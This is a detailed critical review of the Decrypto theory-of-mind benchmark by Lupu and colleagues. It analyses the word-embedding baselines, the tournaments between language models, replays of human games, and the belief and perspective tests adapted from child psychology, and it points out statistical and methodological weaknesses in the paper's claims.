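Lupu and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 2,048, with Llama 3.1-70B as Interceptor. When K is low, every hint is closely associated with its keyword. Partners then understand each other well even when their embeddings differ, but the hints for one digit also resemble each other, which makes them easy to intercept.

At high values of K, the hints are much more varied. Four keywords divide the nouns into four groups, with about 1,400 in each on average. When K is 2,048, the Encoder can use a large part of each group, including many nouns that few people would connect with the keyword. Such hints come close to breaking the rule that a hint must refer to the keyword's meaning. An identical partner still interprets them all correctly, while the Interceptor learns little from them.

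A partner with a different embedding may not be able to interpret the hint. Lupu and colleagues give the example of a GloVe Encoder hinting at "fire" with K set to 50. The 50th most similar noun in GloVe is "oil", which isn't among the top 1,000 in Word2Vec. A Word2Vec Decoder could still guess correctly, because it only has to rate "oil" as closer to "fire" than to the other three keywords. It might do so if the others were "jazz", "hat" and "answer", but probably not if one of them were "engine".

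Above K = 128, most games played by mixed GloVe and Word2Vec teams end in miscommunication. Miscommunication also becomes more common as K rises when Llama 3.1-70B is the Decoder, because the model correctly interprets fewer of the programs' hints.

This can happen even when the two embeddings agree about most words. Misreading any of a turn's three hints makes the whole guess wrong, so a Decoder that misreads 7% of hints gets about 20% of turns wrong. Over eight turns, it has roughly an even chance of making the two miscommunications that lose the game. If it misreads 15% of hints, the chance is nearly nine in ten. Some games end earlier through interception, so the failing teams' true error rate must be somewhat higher than this calculation implies, but they may still have agreed on the large majority of hints.

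Such disagreements can arise even between programs built with the same method. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) compares three Word2Vec embeddings trained on the same newspaper text from different random starting points. On average, any two shared only four of their ten nearest words to "international". This is a single example, but it suggests that a partner must be an exact copy to read very distant hints.

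Results from Codenames, another word game, also depend heavily on whether the partners match. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board of 25. Kim and colleagues ran 30 games for every combination of clue-giver and guesser, and pairs that used the same embedding won every game. When embedding-based clue-givers played with guessers that relied on WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations, win rates ranged from 3% to 37%. A clue-giver that combined Word2Vec and GloVe won at least 90% of its games with every embedding-based guesser, so drawing on more than one source of associations can solve part of the problem.

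### Why K = 16

Lupu and colleagues chose K = 16 for the rest of their experiments because the two embeddings still agree fairly well at that value, which makes the programs reasonable baselines. Each of the four possible teams played 96 games against Llama 3.1-70B.

| Encoder | Decoder | Games lost to miscommunication | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 0% | 5.56 |
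| GloVe | GloVe | 0% | 5.40 |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 1% | 5.36 |
| GloVe | Word2Vec | 8% | 5.22 |

The differences in game length are too small to rank the teams. Lupu and colleagues report a second set of games between the all-Word2Vec team and the same Interceptor that averaged 6.03 turns instead of 5.56, a wider gap than any in the table.

Even at this setting, the two matched teams lost most of their games, although the partners understood each other perfectly. Llama 3.1-70B intercepted them often enough to win about 85% of its games, and an embedding program playing as the Interceptor won every game against them.

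### What the comparison with language models means

Lupu and colleagues describe a matched pair as sharing perfect theory of mind, in the form of a common strategy and embedding. They treat its performance as an upper bound for measuring other players. In the ICML 2026 abstract, they repeat the comparison more cautiously, writing that language models lag behind the programs "on key game metrics".

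The upper bound applies only to perfectly matched partners with a high K. The programs that played the language models used K = 16 and would have lasted longer with a larger K. They are therefore a deliberately weakened version of the best possible pair, and a language model could beat them while still falling far short of the upper bound.

"Perfect theory of mind" is also a generous description of what a matched pair has, which is closer to a secret key. The keywords and the embedding together assign a digit to every noun in the stock, and both partners work out the same assignment without communicating. Only the keywords have to stay secret, since an Interceptor gains little from having the same embedding as the team. The GloVe team lasted 4.25 turns against a GloVe Interceptor and 4.45 against a Word2Vec one.

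The description is accurate if theory of mind means only predicting correctly what a partner will do, because the Encoder always predicts the Decoder's answer correctly. But the prediction is right only because the Decoder is a copy of the Encoder. The Encoder would make the same prediction for a stranger, and the programs do badly with strangers, including the human Encoders whose hints they had to decode. The programs also don't learn from their mistakes. After a miscommunication, a program has the information about which keyword the hint stood for, but it keeps measuring similarity as before.

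Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, argue that what matters in Codenames is whether both players see the same connections between words, and that in a sense no clue is better than any other. Their program contains several simpler players, each of which can have its own language model, and switches between them according to how well each has done with the current teammate. With no advance information about the teammate, it often did nearly as well as the best of those players would have alone.

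Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, describe a player that assigns a probability to each embedding and strategy its teammate might be using, and revises these probabilities after every clue or guess. It performed better than earlier programs in experiments where the players' embeddings might differ. Its method is much like the uncertain version of RSA, in which the Decoder considers several possible speakers. The ability is narrow, but the player does infer something about its teammate from evidence, which the Decrypto programs never do.

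The shared key doesn't fully explain why the programs outlast language models. At K = 16, the mixed teams, whose embeddings came from different texts and methods, did almost as well as the matched ones. All four teams lasted more than five turns, compared with about four for teams of language models against the same Interceptor. At this setting the programs rely mostly on associations that both embeddings contain. They still have the advantage of an agreed strategy, since every hint is a common noun that the Encoder has checked against all four keywords. Variety probably helps too, because a random choice among 16 words avoids the most obvious hint most of the time.

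The main result is therefore real, but it is weak evidence about theory of mind. The programs beat language models without representing the Interceptor, so a player can score considerably better in Decrypto without the ability the game is supposed to test. A language model that loses to them may lack that ability, or it may give hints that are too predictable.

The comparison is still fair for a language model paired with a copy of itself, because the two copies also share all their associations, even though nobody has given them a strategy for using them. Before giving a hint, the Encoder could check which keyword it would choose as the Decoder, and so look for less obvious hints that its partner would still understand.

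## Matches between language models

Lupu and colleagues ran two tournaments among six players: the GloVe and Word2Vec programs and four language models. Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B are Meta models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the only reasoning model of the four, is a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger model R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only closed model because the researchers could not afford more. All four models date from 2024 or January 2025 and have long since been replaced, so the results do not cover current models.

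The cooperative tournament paired each player as Encoder with each player as Decoder, always against Llama 70B as Interceptor. In the competitive tournament, each player served as both Encoder and Decoder and faced each player as Interceptor. Each tournament had 36 line-ups. Each line-up played 96 games, 32 with each of three random seeds, for a total of 6,912 games across both tournaments.

The models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 a model nearly always picks the most likely word, while at 0.6 two copies of the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Each player's earlier prompts and answers stayed in its context, so an Encoder could reread its past hints and the reasoning behind them.

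### How often the Interceptor won

The table gives the share of games that ended in a second intercept and, in brackets, the average game length in turns. Each row is a team and each column is an Interceptor.

| Team | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 71% (5.17) | 89% (3.80) | 92% (3.46) | 94% (3.88) |
| Llama 70B | 71% (5.93) | 98% (4.01) | 100% (3.40) | 99% (3.94) |
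| GPT-4o | 77% (5.77) | 96% (4.15) | 100% (3.59) | 100% (3.90) |
| DeepSeek 32B | 71% (5.77) | 95% (4.33) | 98% (3.94) | 95% (4.27) |
| Word2Vec | 48% (7.00) | 85% (6.03) | 99% (4.66) | 88% (5.44) |
| GloVe | 38% (7.28) | 85% (5.38) | 94% (4.92) | 92% (5.30) |

Teams of language models almost never survived against an Interceptor stronger than Llama 8B. The two Llama teams and the GPT-4o team played 288 games against GPT-4o and won none.

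An Interceptor that guessed blindly on the first turn and correctly on every later turn would end nearly every game on the third turn. Llama 70B's team lasted an average of 3.40 turns against GPT-4o, which is not much longer. If GPT-4o was equally likely to guess correctly on every turn after the first, it must have guessed about four in five codes correctly on those turns.

Lupu and colleagues write that larger models generally do better both as a team and as Interceptor. Their results show a large gain in reading hints as Interceptor but little gain in writing them as a team. When Llama 70B replaces Llama 8B, a model about one-ninth its size, as Interceptor, the language models' games are between 1.4 and 1.9 turns shorter. Llama 70B's team outlasts Llama 8B's by 0.76 turns when Llama 8B is the Interceptor, by 0.2 turns against Llama 70B, and not at all against GPT-4o.

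The DeepSeek model had the best language-model team against each of the three stronger Interceptors, although it is less than half the size of Llama 70B. Its lead was only 0.2 to 0.35 turns. Some of that could be noise, since the teams' averages against Llama 70B differed by up to 0.18 turns between the two tournaments. But the lead is probably real, because it appears against all three opponents. Training on R1's reasoning may be the cause, though the model also has a different underlying network from the others.

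Lupu and colleagues call the DeepSeek model the strongest in matches between language models, but this is true only of its teams. As an interceptor, GPT-4o ended games sooner than the DeepSeek model did against all six teams.

The paper's statement that the word-association programs beat the language models "across the board" also needs qualifying. The programs' teams did last longer than the language models' teams when a language model was the Interceptor. But when a program was the Interceptor, the DeepSeek team averaged 4.70 turns against Word2Vec and 4.62 against GloVe, while the programs' teams averaged between 4.25 and 4.59. A program probably recognises another program's hints easily because both measure similarity in the same way. Part of the programs' advantage over language models therefore depends on facing an opponent that makes different associations.

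### Which player causes the misunderstandings

The cooperative tournament separates the Encoder's contribution from the Decoder's. This table gives the percentage of games that ended in a second miscommunication. Llama 70B was the Interceptor in every game.

| Encoder | Decoder: Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
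| GPT-4o | 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 25 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Word2Vec | 67 | 48 | 34 | 54 |
| GloVe | 67 | 50 | 35 | 51 |

In matches between language models, the choice of Decoder matters most. Llama 8B lost 10% to 25% of its games as Decoder to miscommunication, and no other model lost more than 4%. These figures slightly understate how often the Decoders erred, because most games ended after about four turns, which left few chances to make the two mistakes that lose a game. A Decoder that got 15% of turns wrong would make two or more mistakes in a four-turn game only 11% of the time.

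The Encoder matters too when the Decoder is weak. Llama 8B lost more games with the DeepSeek model's hints than with any other language model's. The two programs, as Decoders, also lost most often with the DeepSeek model's hints, in 34% and 35% of games, compared with 14% to 29% for the other three language models. The DeepSeek model's hints were evidently somewhat less obvious, which fits its team's longer games.

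Models did no better when paired with a copy of themselves than with a different model. Averaged over the four language models, teams of two copies lasted 4.12 turns and mixed teams lasted 4.04. That gap is smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same line-up.

The stronger Decoders already understood nearly every hint, so using a copy of the Encoder as the Decoder could hardly improve on that. The Encoders also did not visibly use the associations they shared with a copy to give riskier hints. They seem to have chosen hints that any partner with broad general knowledge would understand. This makes a model an adaptable teammate, but it also makes its hints easy to intercept, because the Interceptor has that knowledge too. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Codenames. Language models did not beat word-vector players that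 had their own kind as partners, but their performance fell much less with unfamiliar partners.

GPT-4o's results as Decoder also suggest that giving hints is the weak point. Its team lasted 4.00 turns with a copy of itself as Encoder and 4.79 with Word2Vec, a program that picks hints at random from 16 nouns. The team with Word2Vec lasted longer even though it lost a third of its games through miscommunication. The other three models gained little or nothing from the same swap, or did worse, because they misinterpreted more of Word2Vec's hints.

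### Obvious hints and muddled answers

Lupu and colleagues print several turns that they chose as typical failures, so the transcripts help explain the models' mistakes but don't measure how common they are.

In one game, two copies of Llama 8B faced GPT-4o, and the keywords included "horse", "sign" and "house". By the sixth turn, the Encoder had hinted at "horse" with "steed", "charger" and "mount". It noted these three words, looked for something related but different, and chose "beast". For "house", it followed "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" with "shelter", and for "sign" it added "marker" to a list that already included "indicator" and "label". An Interceptor can sort these words correctly without knowing any of the keywords. Such hints don't guarantee an intercept, though, since GPT-4o had intercepted only once in the first five turns.

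Llama 70B came closer to the right idea. On the second turn of another game, it had to hint at "honey", "population" and "equipment". Its earlier hints included "city" for "population" and "machine" for "equipment". Its first candidates for the new hints were "bee", "nation" and "toolkit", but it rejected these as too obvious and chose "nectar", "community" and "hardware".

Llama 70B tried to be subtle by choosing new hints a little further from the keywords, when it should have moved away from its earlier hints. The Interceptor sees only those earlier hints, and "community" is still close to "city", as "hardware" is to "machine". This failure is more interesting than Llama 8B's because Llama 70B accounted for the risk that someone might see through its hints, but didn't work out what the Interceptor would see.

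A third game shows why copies of a model can misunderstand each other. Llama 8B played all three roles, the keywords were "mother", "cell", "fort" and "device", and the Encoder gave "biology" as its hint for "cell". Its teammate matched the hint to "mother", called this a direct connection and never considered "cell". The ambiguity didn't help the Encoder, because this was the first turn and the Interceptor could only guess. Neither teammate seems to have compared the hint with all four keywords, as the word-association Encoder does for every hint.

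Some of Llama 8B's failures as Interceptor were clerical errors. On the eighth turn, when it already had one intercept, it wrote the digits for "desk", "research" and "haunt" in the wrong order. A correct answer would have won the game. Instead, a team that had been repeating its hints word for word won. Llama 8B seems to have made the same mistake on the seventh turn, when it answered 1-2-3 and the code was 3-2-1.

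Errors of this kind inflate the survival rates in the Llama 8B column of the first table. They also mean that part of the gap between small and large Interceptors comes from care in writing down an answer rather than a better understanding of the hints.

### Did the prompt teach the models to give obvious hints?

Lupu and colleagues conclude from transcripts like these that language models generally give rather obvious hints. This is well supported as a description of what the models did. It is harder to say whether they could have done better, because the worked example in the Encoder's prompt contains the same mistake.

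In the example, the earlier hints for "hat" and "fire" are "top" and "heat". The imaginary Encoder looks for different but related words and comes up with "cap" and "flame". It never mentions the Interceptor in its reasoning, though the Interceptor could easily connect "flame" with "heat".

The models followed this pattern closely. Llama 8B's reasoning about "horse" matches the example almost sentence for sentence. It names the digit and the keyword, lists the earlier hints, states the need for a related but different word, and proposes one. Llama 70B began its turn in the same way and considered being less obvious only after working through the template. A model's earlier answers remain in its context, so a first turn in this style may also serve as another example for later turns.

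The prompts are also uneven in their guidance on the hint history. The Interceptor's instructions tell it twice to use the history to its advantage. The Encoder sees the same history, but its instructions for each turn tell it only to use the meaning of the keywords and don't advise it to avoid earlier hints.

The prompt probably doesn't explain everything. The rules, which every player reads, clearly state that the Decoder should be able to guess the code and the Interceptor should not. They also include a subtler example, "gentleman" for "hat". The human players read the same prompts and still won four of their ten games against Llama 70B, though people may be less inclined than language models to copy an example. Models can also give away a secret without any such example. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman, 2026) found that five frontier models let a secret word shape the themes of their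 stories despite instructions not to reveal it, although their short jokes did not give it away.

Lupu and colleagues tested 625 prompt combinations and found that wording mattered far less than model size, but this addresses only part of the objection. They wrote five versions of each part of the prompts for the Encoder and Decoder: the rules, the role instructions and the requests made each turn. Whether the two players had matching versions also made little difference.

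However, a comparison among 625 prompts can't reveal an effect that all of them share. If every version of the Encoder's instructions included an example with near-synonyms, they would all have encouraged obvious hints to a similar degree, and games would have stayed short throughout. The appendix prints only the basic version of each prompt, so it doesn't show whether any variant had a subtler example or none. Lupu and colleagues infer that the models' poor play is more likely due to weak reasoning than to a lack of prompt tuning, but that inference is justified only if some variants lacked a near-synonym example.

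A better test would change only the example in the prompt. One group of games would keep "cap" and "flame", another would have no example, and a third would show an Encoder choosing a hint because it resembles nothing in the history. The third group would arguably test specialists, since its prompt teaches strategy, but the second would still test generalists. If removing the example made hints much harder to intercept, the standard results would partly measure imitation. Otherwise, the case that the models really are weak at planning hints would be considerably stronger.

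### What the matches cost

Lupu and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning cost about $0.10 per seat per game, or about $30 for a full run of 96 games with Claude in all three seats. They used this Anthropic model in other experiments but not in these tournaments. The open models ran on the researchers' own computing cluster, with eight Nvidia A100 processors for each copy of a model.

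A single run is cheap, but six players can fill the three seats in 216 ways. The two tournaments reduce the number of line-ups from *n*³ to 2*n*². For 20 models, that means 800 line-ups instead of 8,000. If each line-up cost $30, the total would fall from $240,000 to $24,000, which is still expensive for a benchmark. Because of this reduction, the cooperative results cover only play against Llama 70B and might differ against GPT-4o, a stronger Interceptor.

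The prompt test was far larger than either tournament, at 60,000 games for each Llama model. Running it with Claude 3.7 as Encoder and Decoder would have cost about $12,000. At the same prices, testing the worked example with two runs of 96 games, one with the example and one without, would cost about $60.

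## Human pairs, and models put in their places

In matches between language models, the Interceptor nearly always won. Lupu and colleagues attribute this to poor hints from the models rather than to a game that is unfair to the Encoder and Decoder, because pairs of people won four out of ten games against Llama 3.1-70B. They then replayed those games with a model in place of one of the players to test how well models interpret hints that people wrote.

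### Ten games at one computer

The two players in each pair shared a computer and took turns at the screen. One of the authors stayed in the room to make sure nobody looked out of turn or talked to their partner. The players knew that their opponent was an AI. They read the same prompts as the models and got no other instructions except help with the input format.

The human players had one small advantage. The program showed each player their hints or guess and asked them to confirm it, so they could catch typing errors. Llama 8B had no such chance when it listed the right digits in the wrong order.

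A second intercept normally ends the game. Here the game still counted as a loss, but the pairs played on to turn eight, and the researchers encouraged them to keep giving good hints. The extra turns were useful for the replays because a different Interceptor might miss a code that Llama 70B had guessed, which would let the game continue.

Without these extra turns, the games lasted 6.90 turns on average, or 69 turns in total. Over those turns, the human Decoders made 11 mistakes and Llama 70B made 12 intercepts, so each happened on about one turn in six.

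Two examples in the paper's appendix, one from the sample prompts and one from the screenshots of the interface, suggest how an Encoder can be hard to intercept. They may not come from the ten games. Both use the keywords condition (1), task (2), issue (3) and device (4), and in both the first two codes are 3-1-4 and 3-4-1. In the sample prompts, the Encoder's hints are "problem", "status" and "machine", then "conflict", "tool" and "state". In the screenshots, they are "problem", "pristine" and "iphone", then "github", "xbox" and "shampoo".

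"Conflict", "tool" and "state" each resemble the earlier hint for the same digit. In the screenshots, an Interceptor could connect "xbox" with "iphone", and perhaps "shampoo" with "pristine", since both suggest cleanliness. But "github" has no obvious link to "problem". It works as a hint for "issue" because programmers report bugs on GitHub as "issues". The Interceptor assigns "github" to digit 2 and guesses the wrong code.

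### Better hidden, but harder for a partner

The number of intercepts per turn is the best evidence that people gave better hints than the models, because it draws on 69 turns instead of ten game results. Llama 70B intercepted the human pairs on 17% of turns. The published game lengths and results imply that it intercepted the four teams of language models on 44% to 50% of turns. It intercepted the two word-association programs on roughly 28% to 34%.

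This led to more misunderstandings between the human partners, whose Decoders guessed wrongly on 16% of turns, while the stronger language models rarely misread each other's hints. The trade-off was worthwhile, since the human games lasted almost seven turns, compared with only about four for the language models' games against the same Interceptor.

The win rate is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for four wins in ten games runs from about 12% to 74%. However, the three stronger language-model teams won at most 5% of their games against Llama 70B, and a team with a 5% win rate has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning four or more games out of ten. Luck alone is therefore very unlikely to explain why these people won more often than the models.

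Their lead over the word-association programs is less certain. Teams of those programs won about 15% of their games against Llama 70B, and at that rate a team would win at least four games out of ten about one time in 20.

These calculations treat the ten games as independent, but the paper doesn't report how many different people took part. If two or three pairs played most of the games, the results could reflect how well those people knew each other. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and don't claim the players were representative. They present the data as evidence that the models did worse than one group of non-experts.

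### How a replay works

In a replay, the program shows a model the recorded human hints one turn at a time. If the model plays Interceptor, the program keeps the human Decoder's recorded guesses. If the model plays Decoder, the program keeps the guesses Llama 70B recorded as Interceptor. The game ends under the usual rules.

This lets researchers compare many models on the same hints without inviting the players back. But a model can't take the Encoder's place, because the recorded guesses were responses to the recorded hints. The study therefore never tested whether a person can understand a model's hints while an Interceptor listens, even though giving hints seemed to be the models' weakest skill.

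Lupu and colleagues tested nine players in both roles, and each played the ten games three times. The players included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, two models that reason at length before answering. The table gives the average totals for ten games, with the original games in the first row for comparison.

| Player | Intercepts, as Interceptor | Human wins | Turns | Miscommunications, as Decoder | Team wins | Turns |
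|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original games | 12 | 40% | 6.90 | 11 | 40% | 6.90 |
| Word2Vec | 8.00 | 40% | 7.00 | 20.00 | 0% | 2.70 |
| GloVe | 9.00 | 20% | 6.50 | 20.00 | 0% | 3.10 |
| Llama 8B | 6.33 | 46.67% | 6.97 | 20.00 | 0% | 3.00 |
| ExploreToM-8B | 4.00 | 43.33% | 6.90 | 20.00 | 0% | 2.53 |
| Llama 70B | 8.33 | 46.67% | 6.80 | 18.67 | 3.33% | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 10.00 | 36.67% | 6.50 | 17.33 | 3.33% | 5.23 |
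| DeepSeek 32B | 10.67 | 30% | 6.33 | 19.67 | 0% | 4.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.00 | 20% | 6.27 | 18.67 | 6.67% | 5.53 |
| Claude 3.7 | 14.00 | 20% | 6.30 | 12.67 | 16.67% | 6.57 |

### Models as the Decoder

A game ends at the second miscommunication, so ten games can contain at most 20. The four weakest Decoders reached that limit every time, so they differ only in how long their games lasted. These four include both word-association programs, as expected, since they can decode only hints chosen by their own method.

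Miscommunications per turn give a fairer comparison. Llama 8B guessed wrongly on about 67% of turns, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on about a third, Claude 3.7 on 19%, and the human Decoders on 16%.

Lupu and colleagues write that all the models were significantly worse than the human Decoders. This is convincing for most of the models, since even GPT-4o misread human hints about twice as often as people did, but not for Claude. Claude's average of 16.67% wins corresponds to five wins in 30 replays, and the reported error is only possible if the three runs produced one, one and three wins. Its best run was one win short of the human result.

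The reported errors are also little guide to how far the results would generalise. They are standard errors across the three runs, so they measure how much a model's results vary when it replays the same ten games, not how much they would change with other games or other people. Word2Vec and GloVe have an error of zero because they make the same guesses every time, but ten games still give only an estimate of their ability.

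Even this narrower kind of variation is large for some models. Llama 70B made 12 intercepts in the original games but averaged 8.33 in the replays, where it saw the same human hints, with a standard error of 1.76, the second largest for any Interceptor. The human row in the table comes from a single run of the games, so some of the difference between it and the other rows may be due to chance.

No Decoder could have won all ten replays, because twelve intercepts in ten games mean that Llama 70B intercepted twice in at least two games, and those intercepts stayed in the record. Games that ended in miscommunication may also be a problem. Lupu and colleagues mention switching off only the rule that ends a game after two intercepts. If play still stopped at a human Decoder's second mistake, a model that did better would have run out of recorded hints.

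### Was the replay fair to the models?

A human Encoder sees each of the Decoder's guesses and can adjust to them. If the Decoder misses a hint about physics, the Encoder may avoid physics from then on. When a model takes the Decoder's place in a replay, the Encoder's later hints still suit the original partner and don't adjust to the model's mistakes.

People can understand a conversation less well when they can't join in or when they miss the start. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment, published by Schober and Clark in 1989, in which one person described picture cards so that a partner could put them in order. The partners, who could ask questions, made almost no mistakes. People who heard every word but couldn't join in got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening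 in the third round got only 68% to 73%.

The disadvantage should be smaller in Decrypto, where the Decoder can't ask questions anyway and a replayed model sees the game from the first turn. Claude's results also suggest that it wasn't the main reason the weaker models failed. Claude had no more history with the Encoders than GPT-4o did, yet it interpreted the full set of hints correctly on about four turns in five, so most of the hints didn't depend on knowledge that only the human pair shared. But the disadvantage could easily account for the small gap between Claude and the human Decoders.

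To measure it, researchers would need to give the recorded hints to new human Decoders. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, did this with a simpler game, in which a player describes one of 12 abstract shapes and others try to pick it out. Sixty new people read descriptions from 40 recorded games and chose the right shape 62% of the time, well above the 8% expected from guessing but below the original players' accuracy.

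Boyce and colleagues also found that newcomers had more trouble with descriptions unlike those other players had given. A good Encoder in Decrypto looks for unusual hints, so new human Decoders might do noticeably worse than the original partners. If these newcomers misread 25% of turns, for example, Claude would be better at this task than the average human newcomer.

### Good scores against models, poor scores with people

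Performance in matches between models did not reliably predict performance with people. DeepSeek 32B had the strongest team in those matches, but as a Decoder of human hints it lasted 4.43 turns, while GPT-4o lasted 5.23. Lupu and colleagues write that DeepSeek also did significantly worse than Llama 70B, which lasted 4.70 turns, but that 0.27-turn gap is about the size of the combined standard error and could easily be noise.

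ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 8B that Sclar and colleagues trained further on theory-of-mind data, did worse than the original Llama 8B in Decrypto. As Decoder, it lasted 2.53 turns, compared with 3.00 for the original. As Interceptor, it averaged 4.00 intercepts, compared with 6.33. This suggests that the extra training did not teach a general ability to reason about what others know.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the model worse in both roles. The evidence for the Interceptor role is weak, because ExploreToM-8B's intercepts varied widely between runs (the standard error was 2.31) and human pairs won slightly fewer games against it than against the original. The safer conclusion is that the training brought no benefit. This is also only one small model, and a model that misreads two-thirds of turns may have problems more basic than reasoning about other players.

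### Models as the Interceptor

DeepSeek-R1 made 15 intercepts and Claude 3.7 made 14, more than any other Interceptors, and each reduced the human win rate to 20%. The paper's caption to these results calls Claude the strongest model in both roles, but as Interceptor it only matched R1 on win rate and made one fewer intercept.

GloVe also reduced human wins to 20%, with only nine intercepts. The win rate depends heavily on whether the intercepts fall in the same game. With ten games, a single lucky guess can change it by ten percentage points. The number of intercepts is the better guide, and by that measure GloVe was close to Llama 70B.

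The paper also contradicts itself about how well people did against strong opponents. In the text, novice humans have a 33% win rate against even the strongest Interceptors, but in the table they have 20% against both R1 and Claude. No Interceptor in the table has a figure of 33%, and the nearest are DeepSeek 32B, at 30%, and GPT-4o, at 36.67%. The table's figure is the better one to use because the table names the models and gives the rest of their results.

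Even the 20% may not reflect how people would do in live games against these models. The Encoders in the recordings chose their hints after seeing Llama 70B's guesses. If R1 had intercepted them on the third turn, they might have changed their approach on the fourth. Some replays also used hints from the extra turns, which pairs gave, perhaps with less care, after they had already lost.

Game length hardly changed with the choice of Interceptor, even though the number of intercepts ranged from 4 to 15. This is partly because the human Decoders' mistakes remained in the record, so a game with a second miscommunication on turn five would end no later than that turn, whoever the Interceptor was.

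No person played Interceptor, so there is no human score to compare with R1's 15 intercepts, and the claim that models lag behind humans applies only to the Encoder and Decoder roles. Lupu and colleagues' more cautious 2026 wording fits the data better than their 2025 wording. People may be good at intercepting. Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from listeners, who could often still work it out.

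### What a sufficient study would need

Most obviously, the comparison needs more games. If the true win rates are 40% for people and 17% for Claude, a study would need about 55 independent games for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each pair played several games, because results from the same pair tend to be similar. The study should also report how many people took part and how well the partners knew each other.

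It would also need new human players in the replays, as both Decoders and Interceptors. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of design for the game with abstract shapes. The study gave descriptions from ten recorded games to four models that can process images, and compared the models with groups of 89 to 107 new human players who saw the descriptions in different orders.

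With no earlier descriptions to learn from, the models did only slightly better than chance, while people did fairly well. After seeing enough of a game's history, the models chose the right shape about 80% of the time. History from other games helped much less, so the models were learning how a particular group described a particular shape. A Decrypto Decoder can also learn from the hint history, though probably less, because a good Encoder avoids repeating earlier ideas.

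Tan and colleagues could also check whether models and people found the same descriptions difficult. When both saw a game in its original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's was 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. The same check in Decrypto would show whether models fail on hints that any stranger would find obscure or on hints that most people would understand. It would require many human readers for each hint, but the existing data have only one.

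Tan and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to every earlier description, but told people only whether their own choice was right. A Decrypto study could avoid this flaw because every player sees the code after each turn.

Replays would still leave out the Encoder, so the study would need live games in which a person decodes a model's hints and a model decodes a person's. Ideally, the players would not know whether their partner was a person or a model, since people may choose simpler hints for a model.

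Since Claude 3.7 was close to the human Decoders, a current model could well match or beat them on the same ten games. Lupu and colleagues published the recordings with their code, so this would be easy to test, but a newer model may have seen the recorded codes during training. New, unpublished games would avoid that problem.

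## Belief and perspective tests adapted from child psychology

In the replays, Claude 3.7 interpreted human hints almost as well as the human Decoders did. But a Decoder can often succeed through knowledge of words alone, so this doesn't show that the model keeps track of what each player knows. To test that directly, Lupu and colleagues stopped games at each turn and asked models what a player had believed or would guess. They adapted the questions from two classic experiments with children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who co-wrote one of the original studies, advised them.

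### Pencils in a sweet box, and three mountains

In 1988, Gopnik and Janet Astington published a study that used a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets, with pencils inside. In the usual form of this task, a child sees the closed box and says that it contains Smarties. The experimenter opens it, shows the child the pencils and closes it again. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before it was opened, and what another child who hasn't looked inside will think. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils" to both questions, while most five-year-olds correctly answer "Smarties".

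The question about the child's own earlier belief tests representational change, the ability to notice that one's belief has changed even though the world has not. The question about the other child tests false belief, as the Sally-Anne task does.

The other experiment is Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder's three-mountain task. A child sits at a table with a model of three mountains that looks different from each side. The experimenter places a doll at another side of the table and asks the child to choose the picture that shows what the doll sees. Young children tend to choose the picture of their own view. The task tests perspective taking, and in Decrypto two players' perspectives differ in the information they have.

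### The Decrypto versions

In the Decrypto version of the Smarties task, the hint history replaces the closed box and the keywords replace the pencils. On every turn after the first, the program sends the Interceptor three separate prompts.

| Prompt | Are the keywords revealed? | What the Interceptor has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | what the four keywords are |
| B | yes | what it thought the keywords were before the reveal |
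| C | yes | what a second interceptor would think they were before the reveal |

A model that answers B or C doesn't see its answer to A. The program also leaves all three exchanges out of the model's context on later turns, so they can't affect the game. Lupu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for models that allow it, which makes answers as repeatable as possible. They counted only turns where the answer to A was wrong, because an Interceptor that has already worked out the keywords has no false belief to report.

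Prompt B measures representational change and prompt C measures false belief. For both, a weak pass only requires the answer to differ from the real keywords, while a strong pass requires it to match the answer to prompt A.

Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the Interceptor answers A with "sun", "music", "storm" and "aircraft". If it then answers B with the real keywords, it fails both versions. If it answers with four other words, such as "sky", "rhythm", "weather" and "bird", it passes only the weak version. To pass the strong version, it has to repeat its four answers to A.

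In the perspective-taking test, the Encoder gives its hints and then predicts the Interceptor's guess. Lupu and colleagues recorded how often this prediction matched the actual guess, and how often the Encoder predicted an intercept, meaning that the Interceptor would guess the true code. An Encoder that predicts too few intercepts is overlooking what the Interceptor can learn from past hints. Lupu and colleagues interpret predicting an intercept on nearly every turn as a sign that the Encoder assumes the Interceptor knows the keywords.

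The Decrypto paper reports results for Llama 70B, DeepSeek 32B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, and o1 (a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model) at high reasoning effort. Llama 8B was also tested on perspective taking, but it didn't understand the prompt.

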